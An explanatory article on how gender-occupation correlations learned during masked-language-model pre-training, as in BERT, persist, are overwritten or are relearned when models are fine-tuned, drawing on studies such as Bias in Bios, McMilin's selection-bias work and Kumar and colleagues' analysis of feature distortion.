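# How correlations learned in masked-language-model pre-training carry over into fine-tuned models

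## Masked language models, fine-tuning and unintended correlations

A masked language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting missing words from the words on both sides of each gap. The best-known example is BERT, which researchers at Google published in 2018. In the training text, both "scalpel" and "he" often appear near "surgeon". Both correlations help the model predict missing words, so it learns both. When the model is later used to sort online biographies by occupation, the link between surgeons and scalpels helps it identify surgeons, but the link between surgeons and "he" can cause it to assign a female surgeon to another occupation.

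In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured how large this kind of error can get. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence of each, which gave the person's job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so a recruiter relying on it would have drawn from a pool of surgeons that was only 11.6% women. When the researchers removed first names and swapped the remaining gendered words ("she" for "he" and so on), the classifier changed its answer for 5.5% of all the biographies.

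That classifier had no pre-training. Its only input was a record of which words occurred in each biography, so it learned every association it used from the biographies. When a model like BERT makes the same mistake, the cause is harder to identify, because the model had already processed many mentions of surgeons during pre-training, and some of the mistake may come from there. Researchers gathered most of the direct evidence on masked models between 2020 and 2023, and most of that evidence concerns gender and occupation in English.

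### The two stages of training

The recipe comes from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). A token is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,000 entries in BERT. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token in the network, and it has 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original BERT models. A layer is one round of computation, which updates every token's numbers using the other tokens in the passage. The smaller model has 12 layers and the larger has 24. Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine the results of these computations, and training consists of changing them. The smaller model has about 110 million weights and the larger has about 340 million.

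Pre-training, the long first stage, needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Their training program picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, and the model has to predict the original tokens. Each picked token has an 80% chance of being replaced by a special mask symbol, a 10% chance of being replaced by a random token, and a 10% chance of being left unchanged. In the sentence "my dog is hairy", for example, the last word might be replaced by the mask symbol, replaced by "apple", or left as it is.

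Devlin and colleagues used this mixture because the mask symbol never occurs in the tasks for which people later use the model, and they wanted to narrow the mismatch between pre-training and fine-tuning. The input does not show which tokens the network will have to predict or which ones the program has replaced, so the network has to keep a representation of every token that reflects the surrounding text. An expectation about the pronoun near "surgeon" can therefore form even in passages where the pronoun is visible.

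After each batch of guesses, the program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. BERT went through a million such steps, roughly forty passes over the corpus, and the smaller model took four days on sixteen of Google's specialised chips. (BERT also practised judging whether one passage followed another in the original document, an exercise that later models often omit.)

Fine-tuning is short compared with pre-training. It starts from a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and continues training on task data, the labelled examples of a single task. The developer replaces the part of the network that predicted tokens with a small output layer that chooses among the task's labels. For the 28 occupations in the biographies, and a model with 768 numbers per token, that layer would need 28 × 768 = 21,504 weights. Only these weights start from scratch, while roughly 110 million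 others come from pre-training.

Fine-tuning then adjusts all of the weights, old and new, together. The adjustments are gentle. Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four passes over the task data, with a learning rate (which scales each adjustment) between a fifth and a half of the one they used in pre-training. Starting from the same pre-trained model, every result in their paper can be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

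Fine-tuned models plausibly inherit correlations from pre-training, since an hour of small adjustments seems unlikely to erase what a model learned over days of training on billions of words. But fine-tuning can change every weight, so nothing guarantees that these correlations survive, and the model may also learn the same association from the task data.

### Where masked models are in use

The chatbots that most people know run on causal language models, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it. Masked models are less visible to the public, and are used mostly because they need little computing power to process large amounts of text. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin et al., 2024), which introduced the ModernBERT models, describes masked models as the workhorse of many production systems. They classify documents, pick out names, detect toxic prompts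 before a chatbot can answer them, and route queries within larger systems. Their main use is retrieval, where a model turns documents and queries into lists of numbers so that a program can match them by meaning. At the time of the paper, more than half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public model repository, were retrieval encoders of this kind.

Little of this had changed by the autumn of 2026. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists three main uses for masked language models: retrieval for chatbots that look things up before answering, scoring the quality of candidate training text, and reward modelling, in which a model grades another model's outputs during training. An association inherited by a quality filter could therefore influence which documents a much larger model learns from, though the paper does not test this. The masked-word objective is also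 used in text generation. According to *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026), the training loss of masked diffusion models, one family of text generators, amounts to a mixture of classical masked-word losses.

Masked-language-model pre-training has changed since BERT. ModernBERT masks 30% of tokens and was trained on two trillion of them, hundreds of times as much text as BERT. Park and colleagues found that low masking rates suit classification and high ones suit retrieval, and they mix passages masked at 5% with others masked at 50%. The experiments on gendered correlations, however, mostly used BERT and two variants from 2019, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa kept BERT's design but revised its training, and ALBERT is a compact version whose layers share weights. It is an open question whether the results hold as strongly for newer encoders. They are still relevant, because many systems in use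 at the end of 2024 ran on the original BERT, according to Warner and colleagues.

### When a correlation is unintended

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) use "correlation" for an association between words or concepts that researchers can find by probing the model or that makes the model brittle in an application. They focus on correlations learned in pre-training that are "undesirable for certain applications". They largely avoid the words "bias" and "fairness" for their own results because they consider both subjective and culturally variable. An unintended correlation, then, is a learned association that users do not want to influence the model's decisions on a given task.

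Whether a learned correlation is a problem depends on the task. A historian studying how often the texts of some period present surgeons as men needs a model that has learned the link between "surgeon" and "he"; a model without it would be useless. The link between "surgeon" and "scalpel" is harmless in the biographies but unwanted in a program that has to separate reviews of medical instruments from reviews of craft knives. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) made a similar point about detectors of abusive comments in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They wrote that every machine learning model is designed to express a bias, and that theirs was meant to be biased against toxic comments. It was not meant to give a high score to a harmless sentence such as "I am a gay man", but early versions did.

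Dixon and colleagues also distinguished unintended bias from unfairness, which they attributed to how a model is used. For example, a detector might score comments containing the word "gay" too highly. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, it silences people who use the word. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish them as they go, those people's comments appear sooner than everyone else's. If moderators publish everything in one batch, the error may not affect the commenters. The correlation is the same in all three cases, so measuring the model alone cannot show how much harm it does.

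The surgeon's pronoun is objectionable in the biography task because it competes with better evidence. *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models* (Webster, 2020), the post that also supplies the pairing of surgeons with scalpels, describes gendered correlations as priors, meaning what a model would predict before using the evidence in a particular input. If a biography mentions a surgical residency and twenty years in an operating theatre, a model that lets "she" outweigh this ample evidence of the person's profession is relying on its prior.

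An ideal model may still have some notion of gender. Webster and colleagues point out that a model could be equally accurate on men's and women's biographies because it accounts for differences in how people describe the two. It may need to do this, for example, when a surgeon's biography mentions a women's health clinic. The definition is also weak because it depends on what users want, and a developer who has never thought about gender has no clear preference for the model to violate. In practice, researchers supply the preference themselves by choosing tasks where almost anyone would agree that gender should not decide the answer.

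### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "bias transfer hypothesis" in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. The strong form of the hypothesis is that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pre-trained model persist through fine-tuning and affect its behaviour on the task, where they can cause further harm. The weaker form is that the pre-trained model at least mostly determines the harms that appear later. "Bias" here means statistical associations that result in harm to historically marginalised groups, so it is narrower than "unintended correlation".

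Steed and colleagues trace the weaker form to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2021), a long survey of large pre-trained models that developers adapt to many purposes. Because most of the learning happens in pre-training and adaptation is meant to be light, Bommasani and colleagues anticipated that the internal properties of the pre-trained model would "significantly" determine many of the harms users experience. This is a more cautious claim than saying that they would "mostly" determine those harms.

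The labels "strong" and "weaker" are also somewhat misleading. Read literally, the strong form requires only that biased associations carry over into the fine-tuned model, however much they contribute to its final decisions. The weaker form is about the share they contribute, and it could be false even when a good deal of bias carries over. Steed and colleagues tested the strong form by a stricter standard, which required bias in the pre-trained model to have a larger effect on the classifier's behaviour than bias in the task data. If a result doesn't meet that standard, the pre-trained model's bias may still have a smaller effect.

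If the hypothesis is right, the organisation that trains a model can correct it once for every later application. Otherwise, such corrections achieve little, and each developer has to examine the task data and the finished classifier. Bommasani and colleagues add that ethical and legal responsibility for a harm depends on tracing it to its source. By 2025 opinion had moved against the hypothesis for masked models. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) write that earlier work largely found that it fails when developers fine-tune these models, but they report the opposite for causal models that receive their task as a written instruction. They caution that "transfer" sounds causal, but most studies, including their own, establish only correlation.

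### Inherited, relearned, or both

That caution matters because different mechanisms can lead a fine-tuned model to the same biased decision. In the earlier example, a fine-tuned BERT fails to label a female surgeon's biography "surgeon".

A fine-tuned model may inherit the association from pre-training. This is clearest when the task data don't support the association, because half of the surgeons in them are women and their biographies read just like the men's. If the model still treats "she" as evidence against "surgeon", it must have learned to do so in pre-training.

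Or the model may have relearned the association from the task data. Even if someone removed every trace of the link between surgeons and "he" from a checkpoint, fine-tuning could restore it within an hour if about 85% of the surgeons in the training biographies were men, as in the collection of De-Arteaga and colleagues. Their classifier without pre-training also makes the error, so biographies alone are enough to produce it.

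In ordinary use, a fine-tuned model can probably acquire bias from both pre-training and its fine-tuning data. As Steed and colleagues note, the cultural habits that shape Wikipedia also shape the biographies people post online, so both stages can expose a model to the same bias. A pre-trained model that leans towards "he" for surgeons will then tend to lean the same way after fine-tuning, whether or not the bias carried over from pre-training. A correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning is not enough to show that it did.

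The two sources may also reinforce each other. Pre-training could produce a representation from which gender is easy to extract, and fine-tuning could then link that feature to the occupations in the task data. In that case, it makes little sense to assign each stage a percentage of the error. The sources can also be redundant, if each is sufficient to produce the wrong label without the other. Removing the association from only the pre-trained model will then bring no improvement, because the task data still supply it, and balancing only the task data may bring none either, because the pre-trained model still supplies it. A null result from either experiment therefore doesn't show that the source it targeted is incapable of causing the error.

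## How predicting masked words stores correlations from the corpus

Pre-training can contribute to the error on female surgeons only if it stores the link between "surgeon" and "he" in the weights. It does store this link, because of the arithmetic of masked-word prediction.

### The loss and its minimum

A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's predictions are, and training lowers it step by step. For one masked word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 for the correct word costs 0 nats, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The loss that Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, write down for the whole corpus is the average of these costs:

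loss = average of −log q(w | c)

Here w is the hidden word, c is the context (the text left visible), and q(w | c) is the probability the model assigns to w in that context.

Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, show what minimises this average. Let p(w | c) be the share of cases in which w fills the gap when the context is c. The average loss in that context is then a sum of two terms:

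−Σ p(w | c) log q(w | c) = −Σ p(w | c) log p(w | c) + Σ p(w | c) log [p(w | c) / q(w | c)]

The term that contains only p is the entropy of the gap, which measures how unpredictable the word is. It depends only on the corpus, so training cannot lower it. The term that compares p with q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every word. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the corpus's conditional frequencies.

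Suppose, using invented numbers, that "his" fills the gap in 80% of the sentences of the form "The surgeon washed ___ hands", and "her" in the other 20%. A model that predicts 80/20 has a loss of 0.223 nats for each "his" and 1.609 for each "her", which averages 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500 nats per gap. A model that predicts 50/50 has a loss of 0.693 every time. Training therefore favors learning the association, which lowers the average loss by 0.193 nats per gap. It does not favor exaggerating the association, since a model that predicts 95/5 has an average loss of 0.640.

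Training reaches the 80/20 prediction through small corrections. Each "his" in the corpus pushes the model's score for "his" up, and each "her" pushes it down. If q is the current probability of "his", the upward push is proportional to 1 − q and the downward push to q. Weighted by how often each word occurs, the pushes cancel when 0.8 × (1 − q) = 0.2 × q, which gives q = 0.8.

If "scalpel" fills 80% of the gaps in sentences about what a surgeon is holding, and "pen" fills the rest, learning this association lowers the loss by the same 0.193 nats. The loss has no term that separates the useful association from the unwanted one.

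Because the masks are placed at random, the model also learns the association in reverse, from pronoun to occupation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a corpus has 100 sentences about surgeons, 80 with "his" and 20 with "her", and 100 about nurses, 10 with "his" and 90 with "her". When the occupation is masked, the best estimate of the probability of "surgeon" is 80/90, or 89%, if the sentence contains "his", and 20/110, or 18%, if it contains "her". A classifier that infers occupations from biographies also predicts in this direction.

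The context in these formulas is the whole visible passage. If an earlier sentence calls the surgeon "Maria", the masked pronoun is nearly always "her", and a model that minimizes the loss would predict "her" with near certainty. Such a model would use the link between "surgeon" and "his" only to the extent that the rest of the passage leaves the pronoun uncertain.

Real models fall short of this minimum. Most passages occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and its predictions for different gaps can conflict. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that a masked model can produce far more conditional probabilities than are needed to determine the probability of every complete sentence, and nothing forces them to be consistent. Small changes of wording can also change a prediction sharply. In one example from Torroba Hennigen and Kim, BERT gives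 "man" a probability of about 3% in "The ___ was at the casino" but about 0.002% when "is" replaces "was". A score that measures an association from a single sentence can therefore be misleading.

### Correlations that exist only in the corpus

A model that learned its corpus perfectly would also learn the ways the corpus misrepresents the world. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rebuilt BERT's training corpus as closely as they could from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Male terms made up 1.83% of the rebuilt corpus and female terms 1.30%, although men and women are roughly equal in number.

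One cause of such gaps is reporting bias, the tendency of people to write about what is notable and leave out what is obvious. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which news text mentions far more often than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. Writers may also leave out the colour of grass because readers can assume it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers in large text corpora less often state the colour of objects that have one typical colour.

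Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) report in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that earlier studies repeatedly found that smaller models such as RoBERTa amplify reporting bias, while their own results suggest that very large models can overcome some of it. The loss alone does not encourage amplification, since it penalises a prediction of 95/5 when the split in the corpus is 80/20. But the way people use a model can amplify what it has learned, because a program that always picks the most probable word turns an 80/20 preference into 100/0.

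Selection bias can also create a correlation between things that are unrelated in the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country had as many women as men in both 1850 and 1950, but an encyclopedia covers 10 men and 2 women from 1850, and 12 men and 8 women from 1950. Gender is unrelated to the year in the country's population, but the share of women in the encyclopedia rises from 17% to 40%, so a model that learns from it can use the year to predict the pronoun.

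In *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) proposes that many spurious correlations arise from selection bias. In McMilin's account, gender, date and place all affect a person's access to resources, and access affects who becomes notable enough for a Wikipedia entry. This makes access a collider, the statistical term for a common effect of several variables. Among the people selected, gender, date and place become correlated even if they are independent in the whole population.

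McMilin devised the masked gender task to look for such correlations. The model fills the gap in sentences such as "___ was a teenager, in 1953", which contain no evidence of gender. The sentences vary in tense, stage of life and year, from 1801 to 2011. Another set replaces the year with one of twenty countries, the ten ranked lowest and the ten ranked highest for gender equality. For each sentence, McMilin separately added up the probabilities of the male words and the female words among the model's top five predictions.

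Female words became more probable with later years in both pre-trained models tested, with a correlation of 0.83 in BERT large and 0.76 in RoBERTa large. They also became more probable with a country's rank (0.48 and 0.72). Each point averages 36 sentences, so the pattern is weaker for individual sentences. Male words became only slightly less probable with later years (−0.12 and −0.29), partly because both models predicted more gendered words of either kind for years after 2000.

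These results fit the selection account but do not prove it, since McMilin drew the causal diagram from intuition and domain knowledge. Comparing the two models gives the account some further support. RoBERTa's training text included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT's did not. When McMilin put the names of Reddit forums into the sentences, ordered by their share of female commenters, the correlation with female words was 0.34 in RoBERTa and 0.05 in BERT. Some of the forum names, such as "nfl", are not gender-neutral, but the same names produced almost no correlation in BERT.

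Selection bias cannot fully explain the surgeon's pronoun, because many links between gender and occupation reflect real inequalities. McMilin chose dates and places instead because the population is about evenly split between men and women at any time and place. A corpus can reproduce, exaggerate or understate a real inequality, and the loss is lowest when the model matches whatever the corpus contains.

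The follow-up paper, *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2024), examines when these correlations affect a prediction. McMilin calls a task unspecified if nothing in the input determines the answer. In a simulation with two independent variables, selecting about 5% of the cases made them correlated. The correlation strongly distorted predictions when the task was unspecified and hardly affected them otherwise.

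Sentences about a doctor show the same contrast in a real model. In "The doctor told the woman that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the gap refers to the woman. Adding an early or a late date changed RoBERTa large's probability of a female pronoun by only 0.5 percentage points. With "someone" instead of "the woman", the change was 16.4 points. McMilin used the size of this change to detect unspecified sentences. With RoBERTa large, the method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on specified and unspecified sentences) of 84%.

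Clear evidence of a person's gender does not fully remove the date's influence, however. On simpler sentences such as "The female engineer said that ___ would need more time to complete the project", the method's accuracy with RoBERTa large fell to 57%, close to chance. In 61% of the simple sentences that stated the person's gender, the date still moved the prediction by more than half a point. A shift of half a point is small, but the date should have had no effect on these sentences.

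The correlations with date and place also appeared in much larger causal models, up to GPT-3.5. A thousandfold difference in the number of weights had little effect on their strength, and training after pre-training had a larger effect. Model size should matter little if the correlations come from the text, since a larger model fits the same frequencies at least as closely.

### How the associations form

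The loss explains why a model benefits from learning an association, but not how random masks teach it something useful for a later task. One theory is that some masks happen to resemble the task. For example, predicting a masked "like" in "I like this movie" is practice in judging sentiment, and predicting a masked "surgeon" in a biography is practice in judging occupation.

Zhang and Hashimoto tested this theory by continuing BERT's pre-training on text from three classification tasks. Masking only task-related words gave the best results after fine-tuning. Random masking gave results closer to those of a model trained without any task-related masks than to this best case. Even the model without task-related masks did better than BERT without the extra training. Most of the benefit of random masking therefore came from masks with no evident connection to the task. A model can presumably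 acquire its gender associations in the same undirected way, though the experiment did not examine gender.

Zhang and Hashimoto propose that the model learns from these generic masks which words depend on each other. They measure dependence by conditional mutual information, which is how much one word reveals about another when the rest of the sentence is known. They prove that the error in a model's implied estimate of this quantity is at most the Kullback–Leibler term in its loss, so a model with a low loss must get these dependencies roughly right.

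In one check, researchers linked words in 389 short sentences wherever BERT's predictions implied a strong dependence. These links matched 58.7% of the grammatical connections that linguists had marked. Links based on simple co-occurrence, which ignores the rest of the sentence, matched 33.9%, and random links matched 28.5%. A masked model thus learns more than which words appear together, because its predictions also use the rest of the sentence. For example, if a surgeon's first name already determines the pronoun, the word "surgeon" adds no information, so connecting it to the pronoun in that sentence would not reduce the loss.

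*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) examines where a network stores co-occurrence. The paper studies a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network BERT uses, trained to predict masked words in artificial documents where every word belongs to exactly one topic. It proves that the embeddings can encode the topics, because words from the same topic end up with more similar embeddings. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token's update draws on every other token, can also encode them. When either the embeddings or attention was frozen, the other encoded the topics instead.

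BERT's embeddings show the same pattern, with "frog" closer to "toad" and "lizard" than to "Mozart" or "algebra". But the theory fits words like "scalpel" better than pronouns like "he", because its proofs require that topics share no words, and pronouns occur in texts on every topic. The theory also suggests that an association can be stored in more than one part of the network, which would make it hard to remove by editing one component.

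The most detailed record of gender bias forming during training comes from a causal language model rather than a masked one. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. They saved checkpoints throughout forty passes over the text and tested how well a simple classifier could tell female from male words by their embeddings.

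For roughly the first third of the first pass through the training data, the model had no settled way of representing gender. It then gradually concentrated the information in one of the numbers that make up each embedding. After about four passes, that number alone separated female from male words with about 90% accuracy, compared with 93% for the whole embedding. It mainly marked words as female, while information about male words remained spread over the other numbers.

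The model learned gender associations for different occupations at different times. "Nurse" leaned female earlier in training than "receptionist", although both ended up strongly female. The researchers suggest that frequency explains the difference, since "nurse" occurred 783 times in the text and "receptionist" only 66 times. "Nurse" also had a stronger statistical association with female words. At first, an occupation's bias depended mostly on how common the word was. Later it correlated, at about 0.4, with the occupation's actual shares of men and women in US labour statistics, which the model could have learned only indirectly through the text.

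Work from 2026 suggests that early formation is not limited to that design. Trhlik and colleagues trained a small relative of BERT on a corpus of about 100 million words. Its bias scores rose early and then levelled off, while its language ability improved more gradually. Deleting the toxic and hateful sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, reduced bias significantly, and by more than deleting the same number of harmless sentences. The scores combine stereotypes about several groups, so they do not isolate how gender associations develop.

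Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found that bias developed similarly in modern causal models. In OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights, bias rose most sharply within the first 7% of pre-training. They also measured how strongly the words in each stereotype were associated in samples of the models' training text. These associations were unrelated to the models' preferences at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onwards the models consistently showed stronger preferences for stereotypes with more support in the text, as expected from the argument about the loss.

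Changing the corpus had less predictable effects. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests that Yahia and colleagues used, but it moved race scores in opposite directions on those tests. Bias also varied with the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) argues that the same training can also make a classifier less dependent on a misleading word. Suppose a word in the task data usually, but not always, goes with a certain label, while the rest of the text determines the label completely. A network without pre-training tends to rely on the word, because a single word is easier to learn from than the rest of the text. A masked language model can compute from the rest of the text how probable the word is. Chiang proves that this probability is at least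 as informative about the label as the word, and as easy to learn from.

In the biographies, the misleading word would be the pronoun. A masked model given a passage about a surgical residency computes that "she" is improbable, and a classifier could use that low probability as evidence for "surgeon" regardless of which pronoun the biography contains. An association between surgery and men could, in principle, make the classifier less sensitive to the actual pronoun. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are exact and that the classifier receives them directly. In practice, developers fine-tune the whole network on unmasked text. Chiang conjectures that the benefit persists after such fine-tuning, and tested the idea on detecting hate speech and identifying names, but not on gender and occupation.

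## What fine-tuning keeps, overwrites and newly learns

A fine-tuned classifier starts with an encoder (all the layers below the output layer) that already links "surgeon" to "he". Fine-tuning changes this link only incidentally, if errors on the task data lead to updates of the weights that store it.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the next training example is a surgeon's biography. The encoder summarizes it as a vector h of 768 numbers. The output layer has 768 weights for each of the 28 occupations. It scores an occupation by multiplying each number in h by the corresponding weight and adding the products, and the softmax function turns the 28 scores into probabilities. The output weights start as small random numbers, so at first every occupation gets a probability near 1/28, or 3.6%, and the loss on this biography is about 3.3 nats.

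The error for an occupation is the probability it received minus the probability it should have received. For "surgeon" that is 0.036 − 1 = −0.964, and for each of the others it is 0.036. In the simplest form of training, the program then computes two things:

change in an occupation's output weights = −(learning rate) × error × h

push on h = −(sum over all occupations of error × output weights)

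The first line moves the weights for "surgeon" towards h, which means those weights pick up whatever h contains, including any trace of a male pronoun. The second line gives the direction in which h would have to change to improve the answer. The program then works backwards through the layers and adjusts each encoder weight according to its effect on h.

The gradient with respect to h depends on the output weights, so it is small and almost random at first and becomes informative only as the output layer learns. The updates to h and to the output weights both shrink as the errors shrink. Once the model classifies the training biographies correctly and confidently, it receives almost no further correction, whichever cues it relies on.

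Fine-tuning no longer uses the word-prediction loss. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the implementation does not update the layers that predicted masked words during fine-tuning, because the new loss does not depend on them. The new loss therefore rewards or penalizes the encoder's link between "surgeon" and "he" only where that link affects the answer on a training example.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a network simple enough that this process can be worked out exactly. The encoder's features are weighted sums of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of those features. Each training example changes the encoder's weight on an input in proportion to the product of the output weight, the error and the input's value, so the weight never changes if the input is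 zero in every training example.

An invented example shows what this means for an inherited association. Let s measure how much surgical vocabulary a biography contains, and let g be +1 for "he", −1 for "she" and 0 if there is no pronoun. The pre-trained encoder computes a single feature, 3s + g. The task data contain only biographies without pronouns, and the correct score is 20s. If the output weight starts at zero and the steps are very small, the equations of Kumar and colleagues give a final encoder of 5s + g and an output weight of 4. The classifier's score is therefore 20s + 4g. This fits every training example perfectly because g is always 0 in the task data, but in a biography with pronouns, "he" raises the score by 4 and "she" lowers it by 4.

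If the developer had frozen the encoder and trained only the output layer, the score would have been 20s + 6.7g, which gives the pronoun a third of the weight of surgical vocabulary. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced that ratio to a fifth, so it weakened the association but did not remove it.

Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion". They worry that changing some good features and not others can spoil them for unfamiliar inputs. In their image classification experiments, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar kinds of images and 59.3% on unfamiliar ones, while training only the output layer gave 82.9% and 66.2%. But the changed and unchanged features were less clearly divided than in the theory. On one set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images almost as far as those of familiar ones (0.0167 against 0.0188).

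Training the output layer first and then the whole network gave the best averages, 85.7% and 68.9%, and on the animal photographs it moved the features about a twentieth as far. In a text model, the same method would presumably preserve more of what the model learned in pre-training, including unwanted associations, but Kumar and colleagues did not test it on text.

### How much of the encoder changes

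Fine-tuning a language model also involves comparatively few updates. In MNLI, a widely used task, the model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Three passes over its 393,000 training pairs, at 32 pairs per update, take about 37,000 updates, compared with a million in BERT's pre-training. If the learning rate is a fifth of that used in pre-training, the sum of the learning rates over all updates is less than 1% of the pre-training total. This sum is only a rough guide to how far the weights move, but it explains why much of the encoder can stay close to its pre-trained weights.

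Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) made the most direct measurements in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* For 5,000 tokens, they calculated how similar each token's representation was to every other token's at each layer of BERT, before and after fine-tuning. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that fine-tuning had left the arrangement of the tokens' representations unchanged.

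Fine-tuning hardly changed the layers nearest the input. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation with the original model was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer, and accuracy on the task dropped little as long as the last two layers could change. A model fine-tuned to find answers in a passage stayed close to the original up to layer 7 of 12, while one fine-tuned to parse grammar changed from layer 4 or 5 upwards. Whether fine-tuning changes only the top layers therefore depends on the task.

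Those figures are for Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pre-training text. Representations changed considerably more for text from the task. A fine-tuned model is therefore closer to the pre-trained one on inputs unlike the task data, and inherited associations are more likely to survive there.

Merchant and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular kind of information from a model's representations. The probe for coreference, which identifies expressions that refer to the same person or thing, scored 95.7 on the original BERT, 0.5 points lower after fine-tuning on MNLI, and 1.2 points lower after fine-tuning on parsing. These small drops are less informative than they look, because even on a network with random weights the probe scored only 6.2 points lower than on the original BERT. But the probes for other linguistic features also lost little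 after fine-tuning, and for most of them the gap between the original BERT and the random network was much larger.

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that, across five tasks, fine-tuning moved the representations of examples with different labels further apart while largely preserving their original arrangement. But information that survives in the encoder need not affect decisions. Merchant and colleagues point out that fine-tuned models often retain grammatical information that they apparently do not use. Neither paper tested gender associations.

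### When the prior decides the answer

An inherited association matters most when the rest of the input says little. The arithmetic of odds shows why. For an ideal reasoner,

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

For a biography of a female surgeon who works in a hospital, a model might start with prior odds of 4:1 for "nurse" over "surgeon". If the text describes a surgical residency and years of operations, and such a text is ten times as likely for a surgeon as for a nurse, the odds become 10:4 in favour of "surgeon". The model then gives "surgeon" a probability of 71% and predicts it correctly. If the text mentions only an interest in surgical care, which is twice as likely for a surgeon, the odds for "surgeon" are 2:4. Its probability is then 33%, and the model predicts "nurse".

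The prior is the same in both cases, but it changes the answer only where the evidence is weaker than 4:1. A test set full of detailed biographies might therefore not reveal the prior at all. Similarly, in McMilin's sentences about a doctor, described earlier, an irrelevant date affected the pronoun mainly when the text didn't make the person's gender clear.

Task data can correct the prior only through the model's errors, and detailed biographies produce small errors. When the evidence favors "surgeon" 100:1, the model gives "surgeon" a probability of 96% despite its prior, so the error is 0.04. In the ambiguous case the error is 0.67, about 17 times as large. Fine-tuning on many biographies of women surgeons could therefore leave much of the prior in place if almost all of them state the profession plainly.

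A network need not follow this arithmetic exactly. Its output layer can come close because it adds up contributions to a score, and adding log odds is equivalent to multiplying odds. But it may treat "residency" and "operating theatre" as independent evidence although they usually occur together, or give the pronoun more weight than its frequency justifies. The pronoun may also affect how the encoder represents the other words, in which case the prior and the evidence are no longer separate quantities.

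### Competing cues and the HANS test

A harder case is when the task data contain the unwanted cue and it agrees with a better one. If nearly all the surgeons in the training biographies are men, both "he" and a description of surgical training predict the label. Many classifiers fit such data equally well, and training runs that differ only in random seed can produce different ones, though some are much more likely than others.

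Researchers have studied this competition most closely on MNLI. Among training pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, 90% are labeled "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second. A model can do well on such pairs by checking only for shared words. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs that tests for this shortcut. For example, "the lawyer followed the judge" does not imply "the judge followed the lawyer", although the words are identical. A model that always answers "entailment" when the words match gets about half of HANS right, no better than guessing.

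BERT did little better than that in early tests. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found this puzzling because the training data supported the better cue, who did what to whom, and probes can recover it from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy. They proposed that which cue the model uses depends on how easily it can extract each one after pre-training and on how many training examples contradict the worse one.

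They measured how easily a feature can be extracted using minimum description length. A classifier learns to detect the feature from a growing number of examples, and the description length is the number of bits needed to encode the correct labels given its predictions. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits.

They first tested the idea on a small network without pre-training, which had to classify sequences of ten numbers. The misleading cue was the presence of the number 2. When the reliable cue was the presence of the number 1, which is equally simple, the network ignored the misleading cue after only 200 counterexamples among 200,000 training sequences. When the reliable cue was that the first and last numbers matched, which is much harder to detect, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

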